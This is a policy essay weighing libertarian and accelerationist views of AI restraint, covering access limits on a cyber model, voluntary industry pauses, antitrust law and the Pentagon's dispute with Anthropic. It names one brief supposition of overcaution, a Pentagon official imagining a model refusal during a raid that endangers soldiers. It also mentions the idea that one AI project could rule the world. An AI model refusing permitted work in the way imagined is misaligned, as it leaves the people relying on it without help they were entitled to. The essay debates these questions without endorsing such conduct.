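A libertarian would answer that Anthropic built Mythos and may decide who uses it. Nobody has a right to a company's product, and customers who dislike the terms can go elsewhere. If Anthropic turns away too many good customers, a competitor will make money by serving them. Congress protected a similar freedom in Section 230, which shields websites that remove material they find objectionable.

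Hayek accepted most of this, with one exception. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he wrote that a famous painter who charges a very high fee does not coerce anyone, because people can live without the portrait. But if people settle at an oasis expecting to buy water at a fair price, and then every spring but one dries up, the owner of the last spring can make them do almost anything. So whether people freely accept an owner's terms depends on how badly they need the product and whether they can get it from somebody else.

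AI customers are better off here than websites. A website that wants to reach everybody needs every internet provider to carry it, but a tester needs only one good model. If two companies each accept 60% of applicants and decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts the tester is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The chance that both accept, as a website would need, is 0.6², or 36%.

The tester's advantage disappears if both companies reject the same people. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. AppSec Santa (2026) notes that OpenAI limited one of its cyber models to verified defenders two weeks after Anthropic's verification program began. But in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher says that Anthropic approved him at once while OpenAI kept rejecting him, even though he had passed its identity check.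 This is only one person's account, but in his case Anthropic was an alternative to OpenAI.

Anthropic says its ban on customers building competing AI systems is standard across the industry. If so, customers who want to build them have fewer options and may gain very little by switching from one closed model to another.

Customers who don't want to depend on a developer's permission can download a model instead. They then don't need approval for each new use, but they do need expensive hardware or a hosting company, which may set its own terms. The best downloadable models also trail the best closed ones, so customers who switch have to accept a weaker model or wait for a better one to be released.

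A gap of a few months would matter little to a student or a company that wants to summarize documents, but it would matter more to a security tester. If a downloadable model took six months to match Mythos 5.2, a tester whom Anthropic rejected in November would have to wait until May 2027, by which time approved competitors would probably have something better.

Small differences between models matter a great deal in this business. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, so the older model missed about twice as many. A client choosing between two testing firms has little reason to hire the one with the older model. The rejected firm is free to leave Anthropic, but it may lose its customers when it does.

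The firm still has alternatives that Hayek's settlers lacked. It can use Fable, apply to OpenAI, download a weaker model or test networks with older tools, as everyone did until recently. A firm that has already built its work around Mythos is more exposed, because Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Advance notice when there is no immediate danger, and a review by someone who did not make the original decision, would help such customers with little loss of safety.

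Good substitutes make it easier for a rejected customer to leave, but they also make the restriction less useful. As with Mythos Preview, a restriction prevents few attacks if criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The libertarian reply is therefore strongest where the restriction does the least good. A gap of several months before substitutes appear would be a compromise, because the people Anthropic rejects would have to wait but would not be shut out permanently.

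That compromise depends on downloadable models remaining legal and reasonably good. R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* describes an August 2026 podcast in which Thierer and two other policy experts discussed the importance of such models and who should decide when a new one is safe to release. Thierer's objection to government control over releases has a practical benefit for the penetration tester. If the federal government banned powerful downloadable models but not closed ones, a tester refused by both Anthropic and OpenAI would find it much harder to get a capable model elsewhere, even if the two companies' admission rules stayed the same.

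## Objecting to coercion and objecting to restraint

People who object to the state forcing AI developers to be cautious are easy to confuse with people who object to developers holding back, whoever makes the decision. Both may call themselves defenders of permissionless innovation, and both mock the precautionary principle. But they would judge Anthropic's pause of the general release of its new advanced models on November 30 differently, because no official ordered it. Someone who objects only to state coercion may think the pause unwise but has no reason to object to it on principle. Someone who believes that slowing AI down causes deaths will condemn it even though Anthropic chose it freely.

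### What Hayek meant by coercion

In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek wrote that coercion occurs when one person controls another's circumstances so that the victim, to avoid something worse, has to give up his own plan and "serve the ends of another". The coercer must threaten harm and intend to bring about particular conduct. The victim still chooses, but the coercer has arranged the options so that only one is bearable.

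A company that delays its own model is following its own plan, so it is not being coerced. It does not coerce its customers either, unless they depend on it as Hayek's settlers depended on the last spring in the oasis. Outside that case, on this view, a company may be as cautious as it likes.

Statutes are harder to condemn as coercion than many of Hayek's admirers suggest. Hayek thought a rule that applies to everyone and is known in advance threatens freedom much less than an order to a particular person, because people can plan around the rule. By that standard, a law requiring every large developer to run published tests is far less objectionable than an export-control letter naming one company.

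Thierer objects more strongly to statutes. In R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he says that permissionless innovation "is just about freedom", calls limits on computing power a "war on computation", and complains that precautionary regulation eliminated nuclear power. He also restates his exception for catastrophe, joining all five properties with "and", which fits the narrow reading that all five are required. But he endorses precautions that companies adopt voluntarily, so his main objection is to coercion.

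Londoño, of the Cato Institute, worries that the White House can punish any AI company it dislikes, as long as it has some legal tool. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, has said he opposes almost all AI regulation, but he supports some safeguards against catastrophe.

### Caution as the enemy

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which 404 Media quotes. He wrote that society had suffered a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, under names such as "existential risk", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle.

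Companies do several of these things without any order from a government. Online platforms usually have a department called "trust and safety" that deals with abuse, and every bank practices risk management. Andreessen was therefore attacking voluntary restraint as well as regulation. He also wrote that deaths are "a form of murder" when AI that could have prevented them was kept from existing.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have had a powerful case if he had stopped at the lives AI could save and not gone on to list his enemies. But the argument that withholding a useful model is a form of murder would also make it a form of murder to release one that helps somebody start an epidemic.

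Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". He and his allies argued that physics favors systems that get better at capturing and using energy. They counted life, markets and intelligence among these systems, and concluded that people should promote AI and economic growth. That conclusion doesn't follow, because physics may explain why something tends to grow but can't establish whether the growth is good. Tumors, for example, are also very efficient at capturing energy.

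A better accelerationist argument is that safety rules would leave a few companies and officials in control of AI. This is close to the anti-coercion objection, and many accelerationists hold both. Andreessen named Hayek as one of his "patron saints" and listed central planning among his enemies. The two objections lead to different conclusions only when a company chooses to be careful or when someone forces it not to be.

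### Four cases

| Case | Anti-coercion view | Anti-restraint view |
|---|---|---|
| A statute requires safety tests | Objects, with possible exceptions for general rules or catastrophic dangers | Objects if the tests could delay a model |
| A company delays its own model | Accepts the company's right to do so | Objects |
| Rival companies agree to pause together | Divided | Objects even more, because no rival is left to go ahead |
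| A government punishes a company for its own limits | Objects strongly | Shares the government's aim if the limits hold AI back, but may dislike its methods |

People who object to coercion and people who object to restraint usually both oppose safety statutes, so debates about those statutes make the two groups hard to tell apart. Asking them about a law that forced developers to release every finished model within 30 days would distinguish them better. Such a law would speed up AI, but anyone who objects to coercion should dislike it as much as a mandatory delay.

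People most often combine the two views when a company delays its own product. A libertarian can say that Anthropic's pause deprives customers of a better product and helps less careful rivals, while insisting that the decision belongs to Anthropic. Similarly, a reader can call a publisher foolish for turning down a good book without wanting the government to order it into print. When Thierer recommended the argument that even a voluntary pause in AI would be bad policy, he was criticizing a choice without asking the state to prevent it.

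### Can rivals agree to pause?

The 2023 open letter on pausing AI called for all the main developers to stop together. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two developers are considering a three-month pause. If both stop, each loses only $100 million in delayed sales, because customers have nowhere else to go, and gains $300 million from a lower risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry, so each is $200 million better off. If only one stops, it loses $500 million as customers leave and gets half the safety benefit, which leaves it $350 million worse off, so neither will pause alone.

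The agreement would also be fragile. Suppose the developer that carries on gains $400 million in new business, plus $150 million from its rival's caution. That $550 million is more than the $200 million it would get by keeping the agreement.

Companies can afford a joint pause because their customers cannot go elsewhere, but that also makes the pause suspect under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges are particularly hostile when competitors agree to limit what they sell. Good intentions may not save such an agreement. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger, because Congress had already chosen competition.

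In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution control to delay introducing the equipment. The carmakers settled the case without admitting the charge. AI developers could similarly present a pause as a safety measure when they mainly wanted a break from expensive competition.

A court might still be more lenient with a short, public pause tied to a specific danger, but few companies would want to be the test case. Informal encouragement from officials would not protect them, since the Supreme Court rejected that defense from oil companies in 1940. AI companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it planned to sue, or ask the president to approve an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants some protection. Either way, they would be asking the government for permission to take joint precautions,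 which they would not need if each acted alone.

People who object to coercion disagree about this case. Strict libertarians think owners may make whatever agreements they like, and regard antitrust law as the real coercion. Hayek later suggested that courts should refuse to enforce agreements in restraint of trade. Under his rule, the two developers could agree to pause, but either could break the agreement at any time. Others see antitrust law as a general rule that keeps markets open. An accelerationist might welcome prosecution because it would get AI moving again, but anyone who welcomes it for that reason is asking the state to coerce developers into going faster.

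### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The fourth case has now occurred. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute began. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were contract terms, separate from the capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model.

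In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

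The disagreement worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took it as a warning. Fortune (2026) quotes him as imagining that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next raid and left soldiers at risk. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used Claude.

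On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

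Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei a friendly email about the latest contract language, saying "I think we are very close here."

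### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not meet the terms of the 2010 law behind it, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal.

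A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 2–1 decision in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to stop it from working, whatever their motive. He reasoned that Anthropic might have no secret switch, but it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI policy.

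Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as targeting deception and sabotage, and thought it did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the secretary and being labeled a security threat.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now,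 Lin's order blocks the sweeping ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

### Which part was coercion?

A customer who refuses to buy does not coerce the seller. If Hegseth had canceled the contract and bought from another company, a libertarian would have had no complaint. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same distinction. Forcing Anthropic to supply an unrestricted Claude would have fitted Hayek's definition of coercion almost perfectly. The ban on unrelated business fitted it just as well, because it threatened Anthropic with harm unrelated to the contract unless the company gave way.

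The remaining label is harder to classify. The Pentagon has good reason to care which software its contractors build into military systems. But the label also marks Anthropic as a threat to national security, and the secretary could have protected those systems by other means. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the Pentagon could have just stopped doing business with the company. The Pentagon's lawyer replied that it had to act quickly. That urgency is hard to reconcile with its decision to keep using Claude for up to six months.

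The Pentagon could use Hayek's oasis example to defend itself. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only language model the military could use for classified work, so Anthropic looked a little like the owner of the last spring. Such a supplier might well have too much influence over the armed forces. But Hegseth himself told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and Anthropic had offered to help him change suppliers.

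### Who took which side

The court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows wide support for Anthropic. The Cato Institute filed a brief with several free-speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Ball signed another with the Foundation for American Innovation. Technology trade associations, the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic.

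They did not all have the same reasons. In the California case, EFF (2026) argued that the First Amendment protects a developer's design choices, including its safeguards. The OpenAI and Google employees work for Anthropic's competitors, so they had no obvious commercial reason to help it. Their employers were less united. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman had been negotiating with the Pentagon before the deadline, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break.

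The docket lists only one brief for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The investor Keith Rabois and Palmer Luckey, who founded the defense company Anduril, also supported the Pentagon. Luckey said he would have gone further (Axios, *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, 2026).

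None of this makes them accelerationists, since a person can want elected officials to control the military and have no view about how fast AI should develop. Opposing restraints on AI doesn't clearly give someone a reason to side with the Pentagon either. Anthropic's limits affected two uses of Claude and did not slow its development, whereas the government's attack threatened the finances of a leading AI company. Ball argued that the attack would make investors more wary of the whole industry, which would then build less.

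Ball's essay on the dispute, *Clawed*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, is the best example of treating the two questions separately. He thought that private companies probably should not set policy limits on the military, that the military probably should not accept them, and that the proper way to restrict surveillance was to pass a law. Yet he called Hegseth's threat an attempt at "corporate murder" and an attack on private property. He suggested that the Pentagon could have canceled the contract and told its contractors not to accept similar terms from their own suppliers. He also applauded AI companies for caring about these uses.

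David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, combines the views but starts out less sympathetic. In RealClearMarkets he attacks "safety-ism" and the officials who practice it, but also condemns the administration's "taste for retribution" against Anthropic. His group's foundation supported the company in court, and BCLP, the law firm that wrote its brief, says it described the government's actions as a threat to the free market.

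Other people who use similar language took the opposite position. Exasperated Alien's *Tech-authoritarian gaslighting* criticizes self-described libertarians who justified the Pentagon's actions, and defends a company's right to hold itself to stricter moral standards than the law requires. Read observes in *What Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon tells us* that the factions don't match the usual party or culture-war lines. The libertarian label turned out to be a poor guide to whether someone would object when the government coerced a company they disliked.

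### Whose interests does the distinction serve?

Critics say it is convenient for businesses to treat state restrictions as coercion and their own restrictions as freedom. A company avoids regulation, takes credit for its caution and can drop it when it becomes expensive. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in companies that would profit from weaker rules, and Luckey's company sells weapons to the Pentagon.

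A deeper version of this criticism draws on Robert Hale, an economist and lawyer at Columbia University, who argued in 1923 that private property itself rests on state coercion. An employer can set terms for a hungry worker because the police will stop the worker from taking somebody else's food. By the same reasoning, Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos only because the law punishes people who steal it. Hale would say the state is involved in both kinds of restriction, and that calling only one of them coercion hides the power of owners.

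A libertarian can grant Hale's point and still defend the distinction. Under property law, everyone knows in advance what belongs to whom, and owners can pursue different plans. An official who orders a company to change its product replaces the company's plan with his own. This is a good answer when the company has plenty of competitors, but a weaker one when a handful of developers control something everybody needs.

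Thierer replies that regulation often serves business interests better than freedom does. He says AI companies are trying to use the law to build a "regulatory moat" that keeps out competitors. Fixed costs make this plausible. A $5 million annual compliance program would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but only 0.05% for a company that earns $10 billion. The argument is much weaker against a law like California's SB 53, which puts its main burdens on the largest developers.

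People have also accused cautious companies of seeking protection from competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Almost every position in this debate benefits some company, so the benefit alone can't show that an argument is wrong. A more revealing test is whether people keep to their principles when doing so goes against their interests or preferences. McGarry defended a company whose views on safety he dislikes, which is better evidence of principle than a trade association's support for a leading company in its own industry.

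### The argument over Ball's liberalism

Ball's former allies in the accelerationist movement turned on him for a different reason. In 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, wrote a *New York Times* article that supported "appropriate guardrails", especially against catastrophic risk. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* recounts that many accelerationists denounced him as a turncoat. In his defense, Ball called himself both a classical liberal and a conservative, and described the state as "a kind of tragic necessity". He was intrigued that AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new kinds of civilization possible, but as a conservative he feared any top-down project to remake the world.

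Compact argues that this exposes a crisis in classical liberalism. Classical liberals want the state to leave business alone because they believe competition makes people richer and intervention leads towards tyranny. But some leaders of the AI industry predict that their products could create a permanent underclass, and many of them were influenced by Bostrom's idea that one AI project might gain enough power to rule the world. Leaving such companies alone could therefore produce the tyranny that classical liberals fear.

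Ball replied that he did not think a single ruling AI was likely, and compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted. People did not choose much of what happened to them. He thinks the Industrial Revolution ended well, but he also thinks a reasonable person at the time could have opposed it.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution answers part of the charge, because that change was enormous and nobody directed it from the top. It is less reassuring if a few companies end up far ahead of everyone else, since steam engines had many owners in 1800. Hayek's definition of coercion applies to private people as well as governments, so a classical liberal can object to a company's power even if the company isn't a state.

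The accelerationists' charge of betrayal makes sense only if permissionless innovation means going as fast as possible. Thierer has always allowed exceptions for catastrophe, and Hayek accepted general safety rules. Someone who dislikes coercion can support a narrow law against catastrophic risk if he thinks the alternative is a disaster, or a panicked government that ends up with far more power. He still has to show that the particular law is necessary, and Ball didn't think Trump's June order met that test.
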